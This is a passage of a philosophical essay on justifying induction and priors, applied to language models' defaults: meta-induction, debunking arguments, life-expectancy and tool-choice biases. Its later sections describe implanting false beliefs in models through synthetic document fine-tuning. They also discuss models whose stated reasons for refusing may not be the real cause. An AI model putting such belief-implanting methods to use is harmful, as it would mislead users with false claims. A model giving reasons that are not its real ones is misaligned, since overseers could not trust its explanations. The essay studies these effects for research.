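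Trusting induction because it has worked so far looks rather like trusting the gauge. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that the two are different. He concedes at the start that Bayes' rule does not solve Hume's problem. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If she assumes that each draw has the same unknown chance of being red, and that every value of that chance was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she assumes instead that the urn began with ten red and ten white balls, seven red and four white remain, so the probability is 7/11. On the second prior, each white ball drawn makes the next one less likely to be white.

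A mind could have a prior of that kind about everything, and expect whatever has happened often to stop happening. Yudkowsky imagines asking such beings why they keep using a method that never works. They reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" The philosopher Wesley Salmon had made the same point in 1957, and Schurz sets out his two arguments side by side:

- Past inductions have succeeded. Therefore, by induction, future inductions will succeed.
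- Past counter-inductions have failed. Therefore, by counter-induction, future counter-inductions will succeed.

Both arguments have true premises and the same form, but the two methods make opposite predictions, so they cannot both be right most of the time. Schurz concludes that neither argument has any value as a justification.

Yudkowsky does not try to persuade the counter-inductive beings. He thinks no argument could persuade a listener that starts with no way of reasoning, such as a rock, so the defence of induction is not unusual in needing a suitable listener. People who want to examine their own reasoning have to use the reasoning they have. This differs from declaring an assumption beyond question, because they can still change a principle that does badly by their own standards.

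He also denies that every self-supporting belief is equally good. Suppose a sheet of paper contains two sentences, "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". The sheet supports itself, but nothing about how it was written would make it match real helium atoms. Human brains, by contrast, were shaped by natural selection, which would soon have removed animals that expected the opposite of what they had experienced. The habits that survived therefore at least plausibly fit the world.

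In a second essay, *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky explains that his view came from thinking about an AI that rewrites its own code. Such an AI has to decide whether to keep the code that performs induction. He argues that anyone who would want it to keep that code should not adopt a philosophy that calls induction unjustifiable. He treats "Does induction work?" as an ordinary question that past experience can help answer, unlike "Why does induction work?", to which "because it works" would be a circular reply. He admits that he has not formally distinguished acceptable reflection from circular logic.

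That admission matters because Yudkowsky's best evidence for the difference is the history of the brain, which scientists learned by induction. A counter-inductive being would draw the opposite lesson from the same fossils. His reply therefore gives a good reason to use induction only to people who already use it.

The two methods still differ in what would undermine them. An inductive reasoner whose predictions began to fail would have to expect more failures, so induction can lose its own support. Counter-induction loses its support when it succeeds, because a counter-inductive reasoner would have to expect successful predictions to start failing. So nobody could both succeed with counter-induction and have a counter-inductive reason to keep using it. This does not refute counter-induction, but it makes it a strange method to rely on.

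A model's approval of its own reasoning is no better as evidence than Roxanne's readings unless the model could have disapproved. Researchers could show a model some records in which its predictions were mostly right and others in which they were mostly wrong, and check whether its confidence changes accordingly. They could also train copies of the model to hold a prior known to be false, then ask the copies to assess it. If the copies approved of the false prior as readily as the original approves of a true one, their approval would be no evidence that a prior is true.

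Yudkowsky's appeal to history suggests asking whether training would have corrected a prior if it had been false. Training would probably have corrected a model that treated Lyon as the capital of France, because so many texts contradict this, but it would not have corrected the assumption that the year is 2024, which was true when the texts that produced it were written.

### If any method works

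In the 1930s, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach argued that people should use induction even though he could not show that it would succeed. He compared the inductive reasoner to a fisherman who does not know whether there are any fish in the sea. The fisherman should take his net, since he may catch something with it and can catch nothing without it. Philosophers call this kind of argument a *pragmatic vindication*.

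Reichenbach's argument concerns long-run frequencies. Suppose someone tosses a coin endlessly and, after each toss, estimates the long-run share of heads as the share so far. If that share approaches a limit, her estimates will eventually come as close to it as she likes and stay at least that close. If it doesn't, there is no limit for any method to find. So if any method succeeds, hers does.

As Schurz explains, the argument proves less than it seems to. The estimate can take a very long time to get close to the limit. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times and then tails forever, the long-run share of heads is 0, but the estimate is 1 after 1,000 tosses and still 0.5 after 2,000. Many other rules also reach the limit, including one that gives 0.9 for the first million tosses and only then switches to the observed share. And most people want to predict the next few events, not the limit of an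 infinite series. A clairvoyant, if one existed, could do that better than induction. Reichenbach replied that a clairvoyant's success would itself be a regularity, which an inductive reasoner could notice, but he did not develop the idea.

Enoch and Schechter (2008), in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, give the vindication a wider scope. They start from another of Reichenbach's comparisons, a blind man lost in the mountains who finds a path with his stick. He has no evidence that the path leads to safety, but if it does not, nothing he can do will save him, so he is right to follow it. Enoch and Schechter think that people's most basic methods of reasoning are in the same position. Someone is justified in using such a method if there is a project that she is rationally required to pursue, and two conditions hold:

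1. She can succeed in the project by using the method.
2. She cannot succeed in the project if the method does not work.

One required project is making sense of the world. People try to do this by inferring whatever would best explain what they have observed, and if that did not work, nothing else would. Another is planning for contingencies. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains, and sees that it is raining, has to conclude by modus ponens that it is time to take the umbrella. Without that step, nobody could carry out such a plan. But no required project depends on *affirming the consequent*, the fallacy of inferring "*p*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "*q*".

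The second condition requires only that this method would work wherever any method would, so other methods may work too. Enoch and Schechter also ignore remote possibilities, such as a possible world where mystical contemplation makes everything clear in a flash, because they have no bearing on what people can actually do.

An objection is that a method can be worth using without giving any reason to believe its results. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the moon is hollow, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. The blind man also has no reason to think that he will reach safety. Enoch and Schechter nevertheless claim that basic methods give *epistemic* justification, the kind that bears on truth. They connect it with responsibility, arguing that it would be unfair to demand a prior justification for a basic method because nobody could have one. That is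 a convincing defence against blame, but it does not make the method's conclusions any more likely to be true.

To apply this account to a model's default, researchers would have to remove the default and see what the model could no longer do. Always writing Python would fail this test, because a model can write good programs in other languages. A preference for simple functions comes closer to passing. When Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference in small networks, the networks became much worse at learning simple patterns. But they compared only a few kinds of learner, and the second condition would require evidence that no other bias could do the same job. It is also unclear whether a model is rationally required to pursue any project, and the explanatory project may belong instead to the scientists who use the model.

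### Competing with rival methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed Reichenbach's unfinished idea about the clairvoyant. An inductive reasoner may be unable to predict as well as a clairvoyant, but she can record the clairvoyant's predictions and start following them if they prove accurate. Schurz calls this *meta-induction* because it applies induction to the success of methods instead of to events. His argument relies on a theorem from machine learning that holds for every possible series of events, however irregular.

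Suppose *m* methods each predict a series of *n* events, each a number between 0 and 1. After each round, every method incurs a loss, such as the distance between its prediction and the event. The most obvious strategy, copying whichever method has done best so far, can fail badly. Schurz simulated four "deceivers", each of which predicted wrongly exactly when the strategy was copying it. The strategy's success rate fell towards zero, while the deceivers' averaged three quarters.

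A weighted average of the predictions avoids the trap. If *L_i* is the total loss of method *i* so far, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_j}}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln m}{n}}.$$

All the methods start with equal weight, and the weight of a method shrinks as its losses grow. The number η controls how quickly this happens. After *n* rounds,

$$\frac{\text{total loss of the mix}}{n} - \frac{\text{total loss of the best method}}{n} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2n}}.$$

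Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, proves a bound twice as large and cites this one. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the smaller bound is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034 per round, so the total shortfall is at most about 34 out of a possible 1,000. Half of this allows for not knowing at the start which method is best, and half for reacting to results that may be due to chance. A larger η reduces the first part and increases the second, and the formula for η balances them.

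The alternating series 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on gives a simple test of meta-induction. An inductive method predicts whichever value has been more common so far, choosing 1 in a tie, and a counter-inductive method predicts the opposite. The counter-inductive method is right in every round of this series, and the inductive method is always wrong. Meta-induction therefore comes to follow the counter-inductive method. With *n* set to 1,000, the weight of the inductive method falls from one half to about 2% after 50 rounds. Over all 1,000 rounds, the weighted mix of the two methods has an average loss of about 0.01, within the bound of 0.019 for two methods.

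The guarantee holds under four conditions:

- The pool of methods is finite and fixed, and the predictor can see each method's predictions and past results.
- Each loss lies between 0 and 1, and the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the separate losses.
- The predictor may give answers in between those of the methods, such as 0.4 when they say 0 and 1.
- The number of rounds is known in advance.

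Schurz relaxes the last condition, which raises the bound to 1.78 × √((ln *m*)/*n*), or about 0.085 in the example with ten methods. He also extends the theorem to pools that grow slowly enough.

The third condition matters more. Suppose the predictor must answer 0 or 1, one method always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, and an adversary makes every event the opposite of the predictor's answer. Feldbacher-Escamilla points out that the predictor is then always wrong, while at least one of the two simple methods is right at least half the time. A predictor can avoid this by choosing its answers at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, but only if the adversary cannot foresee the choice. Schurz instead proposes that a group of predictors divide their answers in proportion to the weights and share the results.

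Schurz uses the theorem to justify ordinary induction in two steps. First, the theorem shows mathematically that following meta-induction is reasonable whatever the world is like. Second, we know from experience that inductive methods have so far done much better than rivals such as clairvoyance, so meta-induction favours them for now. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, describes this as a refinement of Reichenbach's argument. Schurz's argument avoids Hume's charge of circularity because the first step does not assume that nature is uniform.

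But the theorem limits only an average, so it does not show that induction will go on working, or even that the next prediction will be good. A total shortfall of 34 would allow about 34 consecutive failures while the best method was right. Like the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, the theorem is only relative. It does not show that any method in the pool is good, so it is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies to Wolpert that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior, whereas Wolpert's theorem assumes one that is unfavourable to induction.

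Meta-induction also leaves the grue problem unsolved. A method that predicts green emeralds and one that predicts grue emeralds have identical records so far, so they keep the relative weights they started with. Schurz sets this aside by assuming that methods predict in ordinary terms such as "green", and leaves the choice of language to a separate argument. If both methods were in the pool, the combined prediction would start halfway between green and blue, and would favour green only after some new emeralds had been observed.

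The starting weights are themselves a kind of prior, since giving all methods equal weight is a choice. They differ from an ordinary prior because the theorem limits how much harm the choice can do. Schurz notes that a Bayesian with a sufficiently biased prior, by contrast, can stay far from the observed frequencies after any finite amount of evidence.

Meta-induction also applies to priors, because a prior is a method of predicting. Schurz suggests pooling rival priors, including ones that work against induction, and weighting each prior's probabilities by its predictive record. If events are regular, almost all the weight moves to priors that learn from experience. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) extends the account from predictions to general claims, such as that all emeralds are green.

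For a model, this means comparing priors on questions whose answers come in later. GPT-3.5-turbo stated one prior about medical measurements and used another in its own predictions, so researchers could score both, along with an uninformative prior, on the same patients and combine the three in a weighted mix. The model's own prior would gain weight only by predicting better than the others. With three priors and 100 patients, the average loss of the mix would exceed that of the best prior by at most about 0.074. Qwen3-4B's preference for 17 could not be tested this way, because no later event could show that 17 was the wrong number to choose.

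## Judging and replacing a particular prior

Meta-induction can compare priors only where there is a record of predictions. Without one, people often judge a belief by its origin. Someone who says "you only believe that because you were raised to" is challenging a belief without offering any evidence against it, and someone who tells a model "you only say that because you were trained to" is doing the same to its answer. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*.

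### When an origin undermines a belief

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. Pointing this out doesn't undermine the belief, because the memory supports it. A debunking argument works only if the cause it cites doesn't support the belief.

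*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an *irrelevant influence* as something that has affected a person's belief that *p* but has no bearing on whether *p* is true. A fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. For example, the fact that Google trained Gemini has no bearing on the boiling point of water, but it settles who trained Gemini.

Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Studying at Oxford is not evidence for the distinction, and Cohen was disturbed that he seemed to accept it because he had studied there.

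An irrelevant influence does not always make a belief irrational, because otherwise hardly any belief would be rational. Training gave Qwen3-4B its knowledge of arithmetic as well as its preference for 17, so "you were trained to say that" cannot be an objection by itself. But someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a person with good reasons for a belief can ignore where it came from and count a helpful upbringing as luck. Vavova replies that on this view people could ignore even the hypnotist. She argues that an irrelevant influence matters when it gives someone evidence that they have made a mistake.

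We can put this in terms of odds. Let *B* be the fact that training led a model to answer *p*. Someone who has only the model's word for *p* should reason that

$$\frac{P(p \mid B)}{P(\text{not } p \mid B)} = \frac{P(p)}{P(\text{not } p)} \times \frac{P(B \mid p)}{P(B \mid \text{not } p)}.$$

The last ratio is very large when a model names the capital of France, because the model would have learned a different answer from its training texts if another city were the capital. The model says "Paris" only because of its training, but that is no reason to doubt the answer. For a model's assumption that the year is still 2024, the ratio is 1, because the same texts would have produced that assumption in any later year. The model's answer is therefore no evidence of the date, though it may still be true if the user is reading it in 2024.

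Cohen could not go back and study at Harvard to see what he would have believed, but researchers can run a similar test on a model by training two copies on different documents and comparing their answers. If a copy agrees with its documents whether or not they are true, its agreement is not evidence that they are true.

According to Vavova, White thinks these worries get their force from something else, such as disagreement. On his view, Cohen should be troubled because able philosophers at Harvard rejected the distinction, not because of how he came to accept it. With AI models, the worry can remain even without disagreement. If every developer trained on the same mistaken texts, their models would all agree, and anyone who learned about the mistaken texts would have good reason to trust the models less.

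Another reply is that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational opinion, so Cohen's belief may be rational even though the opposite belief would have been too. Vavova accepts that this might be so, but points out that an influence can also make people violate their own standards. Suppose a model's own standard is to judge job applicants on merit, and researchers find that its training made it favour applicants who write in one dialect. Its judgment of those applicants then violates its own standard, even if other standards would have been rational.

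### Evolution and moral beliefs

Estimating the ratio is much harder for values. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. A creature that saw a threat to its life as a reason to seek it out would have left few descendants. Given this influence, it is not surprising that people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Street suggests that evolution acted mainly on unreflective tendencies, some of which chimpanzees seem to share, and that people later came to express these tendencies as judgments.

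Street argues against *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or right regardless of anyone's attitudes. A realist has to explain how these independent truths are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped people's value judgments. If they are unrelated, evolution could have led people to the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, and most of their value judgments are probably wrong. A realist could instead say that grasping moral truths helped people's ancestors survive. Street rejects this on scientific grounds, because a tendency to help one's children spreads whether or not helping them is right. She concludes that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, including those they would hold after reflection.

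The argument depends on an account of human evolution whose details Street herself calls speculative. A realist can also reply that survival and caring for children really are good, so evolution led people towards the truth. This reply relies on a value judgment whose origin is in dispute, but it is hard to see how anyone could assess evolution's effect on moral beliefs without using some moral belief. The realist may therefore be no worse off here than someone who uses induction to defend induction.

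### Five tests

An origin can give us reason to distrust a prior, but it doesn't tell us how far wrong the prior is or how much that matters. Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a particular prior can ask five further questions:

1. Do two methods of elicitation give the same result? If they don't, there may be no single prior to judge, and the tester should examine the behaviour that people will actually rely on.
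2. Is it stable across repeated samples, across rewordings and under challenge? A prior that moves without evidence is unreliable, but so is one that evidence can't move.
3. Is it accurate where somebody knows the outcomes?
4. Does it fit the model's other answers?
5. What does it cost if it is wrong, counting everyone who uses the model?

The test of fit can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model estimates that 90% of men reach age 60, and that 60% of those who do will reach 80. Its estimate of the share of all men who reach 80 should then be 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. If that estimate is 40%, at least one of the three is wrong.

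### How good models' estimates are

In the benchmark *OpenEstimate* (2025), models give priors for 178 real-world statistics from three domains. The priors from frontier models of 2025 were often no more accurate or better calibrated than an estimate based on a handful of samples from the population, and often they were worse. But updating the models' priors with real data tended to give more accurate results than starting from uninformative priors.

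These two findings are compatible. Suppose someone wants to know the average height of the adults in a town. If σ² is the variance of heights, the average of *n* randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*. A model's estimate that is as accurate as a sample of *k* people has an error of σ²/*k*. If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, the best combination weights the sample by *n* and the model's estimate by *k*, which gives

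$$\text{expected squared error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n + k}.$$

The table assumes that the model's estimate is as informative as a sample of five people. The last column shows the error if the model overconfidently gives its estimate the certainty of a sample of 50. Errors are in units of σ².

| People measured | Sample alone | With the model's estimate weighted as 5 people | With it weighted as 50 people |
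|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.055 |

A prior estimate as informative as measuring five people halves the error for someone who has measured five, and makes almost no difference for someone who has measured 50. The overconfident version still reduces the error slightly for the sample of five, but almost triples it for the sample of 50. Anyone who plans to update a model's prior therefore needs to check its stated uncertainty as well as its best guess.

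*OpenEstimate* reports how models did across many statistics, and newer models may do better. Its results are a reason to test a particular estimate before relying on it, but they can't replace that test.

### Life expectancy

A model's prior over men's lifespans is among the easiest to test. Iterated chains have already given one estimate for several models. Another method would be to ask a model for the probability that a man dies in each decade of life. Comparing the two estimates would be useful because the chains may have overweighted long lives if the models ignored how the experimenters drew each new age.

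Life tables record what share of people die at each age, so they provide outcomes for testing a model's predictions. A tester could ask a model for a range of ages that has an 80% chance of including a man's age at death, then check whether about 80% of recorded male deaths fall inside it. If only half do, the model is overconfident, even if it predicts the average age at death correctly.

The origin of this prior counts mostly in its favour. Text contains many real ages at death, so a model would probably have learned a different prior if men usually died at 50. But some kinds of people get more biographies and obituaries than others, and older texts describe times when people died younger. These are irrelevant influences in Vavova's sense, and a life table can show how much they have distorted the prior.

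Even a good match with the tables would not fully justify the prior, because the tables describe people who have already died, and most men who are 30 today will die several decades from now. Using the tables to predict those deaths assumes that death rates will stay similar or change in some expected way, which is Hume's problem again. Insurers face the same problem, so it is not an objection to the model in particular.

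How accurate the prior needs to be depends on its use. An error of two years hardly matters in casual conversation. But if someone retiring at 65 saves enough to last until 83 when she should have planned for 85, she needs 11% more money. She also needs to know her chance of living to 95, so the spread of the distribution matters to her as much as its average.

### Equivalent software tools

When several tools would do a job equally well, the outcome cannot show that a model chose the wrong one. *BiasBusters* (2025) examined such choices among groups of APIs, which are services that other programs can call. In one comparison, all six models chose the same service most of the time for geocoding, which turns an address into map coordinates. They spread their choices more evenly among services that identify the language of a text.

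The benchmark measures a model's preference for a position in the list separately from its preference for a particular service. Shuffling the list removes the effect of position, on average, but not the preference for a service. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and a large Qwen3 model tended to favour and avoid the same services.

Accuracy can't decide between equally good tools, so the most important test of a model's preference is how much harm it does. Suppose five services are equally good and a model chooses among them a million times a day. If it picks one of them 80% of the time, that service receives 800,000 requests and the other four share 200,000. No user gets a worse result, but the other four companies lose business for no good reason. If the favoured service breaks down, 80% of requests fail at once, compared with 20% under an even split. Switching to another model won't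 help much if it has the same preference.

A model can pick the same one of five services every time without holding a false belief. It might correctly rate them as equivalent and still repeat its choice, because it has to pick something. A debunking argument would be stronger if the model rated its usual choice as better. If familiarity had produced that rating, the model might have given it to any well-known service, whatever its quality.

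Telling the model to choose at random would probably not solve the problem, since GPT-4o gave the same answer every time when told to draw from a 70/30 split. It would be better to have the model list the suitable services and an ordinary program pick one at random. The program should pick once per project rather than once per request, so that programmers have only one service to learn and maintain.

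### A moral default

Suppose a model is asked whether a parent should spend money on piano lessons for her daughter or on medicine for strangers' children, and it usually favors the piano lessons. No life table could show whether that preference is right, but several of the tests still apply.

A tester could first compare the model's verdicts with the advice it gives when nobody asks for a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the two can differ a great deal. The tester could also change irrelevant details, such as the daughter's name, and see whether the answer changes. The model's default is unstable if it gives way when a user merely insists, and rigid if it ignores new facts about how badly the strangers need the medicine. Either is a fault on any moral view.

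The test of fit can also require the model to explain why it judges similar cases differently. If parents may favour their own children, the model should be able to say why a public official may not give her own child a job. It might point out that the official has a duty to the public and that the job's salary, unlike her savings, is not hers to give away. If the model permits the parents' favouritism and condemns the official's but can't name a relevant difference, it can change either judgment or find a principle that supports both. Philosophers call the result of many such adjustments *reflective equilibrium*. But people with very different values could each reach an equilibrium, so fit alone cannot show that a moral default is correct.

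The default's origin also makes it hard to use the model's verdict as evidence. Natural selection probably influenced the values of the people who wrote the training texts, and other people with similar values rated the model's replies. If there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, this training would probably have produced the same default whether or not favouring one's own children is right. Citing the model's agreement alongside the opinions of the people it learned from would then count the same evidence twice.

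On Street's own view, people's attitudes help to determine what is right, so a model trained on those attitudes learned from relevant evidence. But Street gives weight to attitudes that survive reflection, and a rater comparing two replies may reflect very little. Raters may also prefer a reply just because it sounds familiar. To meet Street's standard, developers would have to find out what people think after considering the arguments, and decide whose considered opinions to count.

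The harm from an error depends on how the model uses its default. If it lays out both sides and leaves the decision to the parent, she can correct its mistake. If it manages her savings as an agent and moves the money itself, she may not find out until later. It is reasonable to require more agreement and stability for the second use, even if the moral question is the same.

### Replacing the network's prior with people's

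In 2020 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed changing how a system generalises rather than correcting its answers one by one. He was concerned that a network's inductive bias determines which patterns carry over from its training questions to different ones. He wanted people's judgment of what is plausible to determine this instead.

Let *D* be a collection of questions *x* with known answers *y*. The plan is to search for a readable set of assumptions *z*, which might include a few explanations, some trends and some estimated quantities. The search maximises

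$$\log P_{\text{human}}(z) + \sum_{(x,\,y) \in D} \log P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x, z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the assumptions before they see the data. The second measures how well people would predict the known answers if they took the assumptions as given. People need to make these predictions for only part of *D*, because a network can learn to imitate them and supply the rest.

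Once the search has found the best *z*, people read it and use it to answer a random sample of the new questions. A second network learns to imitate those answers and then answers the rest. Because the sample is random, the network trains on the same kind of question it will later answer. What was learned from the old questions is applied to the new ones through people's reading of *z* rather than through the network's bias.

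Suppose *D* contains 100 photographs, in which all the cows are standing on grass and none of the other animals are. One candidate for *z* describes a cow's body, and another is the rule that any animal on grass is a cow. People consider the description of the body 10,000 times as plausible as the rule. If both candidates predict the labels equally well, the description is still far more plausible, and people who use it will recognise a cow on a beach.

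But the description and the grass rule may not predict equally well. Suppose the description is a little vague, so people using it give the correct label a probability of 0.90, while people using the grass rule give it 0.99. Each photograph then favours the grass rule by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. After 50 photographs the combined ratio is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1, which is far too little to overcome the prior. After 100 it is about 13,800 to 1, which is enough.

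More photographs of the same kind would make the problem worse, but a single photograph of a cow on a beach would solve it. The correct label might have a probability of 0.90 under the description and only 0.01 under the grass rule, a ratio of 90 to 1 that would put the description back in the lead. A human prior therefore reduces the need for varied data but does not remove it.

The proposal also faces practical obstacles:

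- A readable *z* would have to contain nearly everything a network could learn from the data, or people using it would predict less well than the network. It might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need other AI systems to help them consult it, and would have to trust those systems.
- People are poor at judging the probability of even one complicated claim, and *z* might contain millions of claims that depend on each other.
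- Searching through possible texts is likely to be much harder than training a network directly.
- Imitating a random sample of answers ensures good performance only on average. A network that gave one disastrous answer in a million would probably pass every check.

Christiano later became less optimistic about compressing so much knowledge into a convenient form, and thought that *z* would probably have to resemble the structure of the trained network itself. Researchers would then have to learn to interpret a network's internal workings, which is itself difficult.

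Even if it worked, the method would replace one unjustified prior with another, since people's sense of what is plausible also comes from habit, upbringing and evolution. The advantage is that people could read the assumptions, dispute them and remove any they found no reason to keep.

### Writing a prior and training it into a network

Giving a network a chosen prior is easier when that prior can be stated exactly. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, gave a network such a prior for small artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule. One contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, much as English can add one phrase after another, as in "under the vase on the table in the library".

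They first wrote a prior that gives a high probability to languages with short definitions. They then drew many languages from this prior and used them to train a network by *meta-learning*, which improves how a system learns. In each round, a temporary copy of the network learned one language from some of its strings and was tested on others. The training procedure adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would have done better on that test. After 25,000 rounds, the starting weights made languages with short definitions easy to learn.

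McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages from earlier research. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian program built for the task, while an ordinary network with the same design needed roughly ten times as many. McCoy and Griffiths's network took at most five minutes to learn a language, and the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days. The network could also learn aspects of English grammar from 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children, a task too large for the Bayesian program.

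The experiment shows that a prior can come from an explicit choice that anyone can inspect, instead of from accidents of the training data. The choice still needs a defence, because "short" means short in the notation the researchers selected, and another notation would favour other languages, just as another programming language changes the Solomonoff prior. The method also worked less well on Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, so we can't assume it would work on those models.

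Developers can change a default in a finished language model by training the model further on examples from the distribution they want. Skobelev and colleagues tried this with people's solutions to programming problems. Before the training, some models produced solutions that were less varied than people's, and others produced solutions that were more varied. Training moved both kinds of model towards the human level. The choice of examples sets the new default, so someone has to decide whose solutions the model should imitate.

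Habits of reasoning can change in a similar way. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to look for counterexamples, and the models also became better at correcting their own wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The new habit is clearly justified, since it helps a model find its mistakes.

### Implanting a false belief

Developers can also train a model to accept a particular claim, including a false one. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, and the target model then trains on them as it did on ordinary text during pretraining.

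*Believe It or Not* (2025) investigated which features of the documents make this work. The experimenters started with poor documents, which contradicted each other's background story, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of automatic writing, such as placeholders for names. They then had Claude revise one feature at a time. The target model's belief became considerably stronger when the documents were made consistent with the background story or stated the claim more directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

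The credibility of the apparent source also made little difference. The belief remained about as strong when the experimenters replaced invented people and institutions with well-known ones, removed all affiliations, or rewrote technical language in everyday words. A careful reader would trust a claim more if it came from a respected institution than from an unnamed source. If training responds mainly to consistency and repetition, a model's confidence in a claim may reflect how often and how clearly the claim appeared in its training documents, but not how good their evidence was. This gives debunking arguments some force even against ordinary factual beliefs, particularly where many texts repeat one unreliable source.

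An implanted belief can also be hard to remove. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared three ways of making a model accept a false claim. The first stated the claim in the prompt. The second trained a model on documents, usually 200 to 500 per claim, each preceded by a marked block containing the claim, so that the model would learn to accept whatever the block contained. The third trained a separate model on 10,000 documents about a single claim, without the block. Training with marked blocks worked better than prompting the original model, but the model abandoned the resulting beliefs when a user pushed back over several turns. Beliefs from the 10,000 documents resisted this pressure better.

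A false belief can therefore be more stable under challenge than some true ones, including the arithmetic that several models gave up under pressure. Implanted beliefs are also useful for testing other methods, because researchers know they are false and where they came from. For example, researchers could check whether a model that holds an implanted belief defends it with invented reasons, and whether any of the five tests would have exposed the belief.

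### Training on reasons

Developers can also give a model reasons for its values. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains the reasons for many of the values it sets out. A model that learns these explanations can give a reason when asked why it holds a value. But the value is justified only if that reason is also why the model holds it.

A model could learn the value and the explanation separately. For example, it might decline to recommend a dose of a medicine and explain that it doesn't know the patient's weight or kidney function. A researcher could test this explanation by supplying both. If the model still declines and gives the same reason, something else is causing the refusal.

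For a stronger test, researchers would train several copies of a model, each on a different set of documents recommending the same value. One set would give good reasons for the value, another would give none, and a third would give bad reasons in equally clear and confident language. The researchers would then compare the copies on cases that the documents did not mention, including cases where the good reasons no longer apply. If the copy trained on the good reasons holds the value because of them, it should drop the value in those cases and keep it elsewhere.

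The copy trained on bad reasons is an important control because the quality of an argument might matter as little as the credibility of its source, which affected implanted beliefs less than direct repetition did. If the copies trained on good and bad reasons behaved alike, the documents would have given the model a value and a defence of it, but the defence would not explain why the model held the value.
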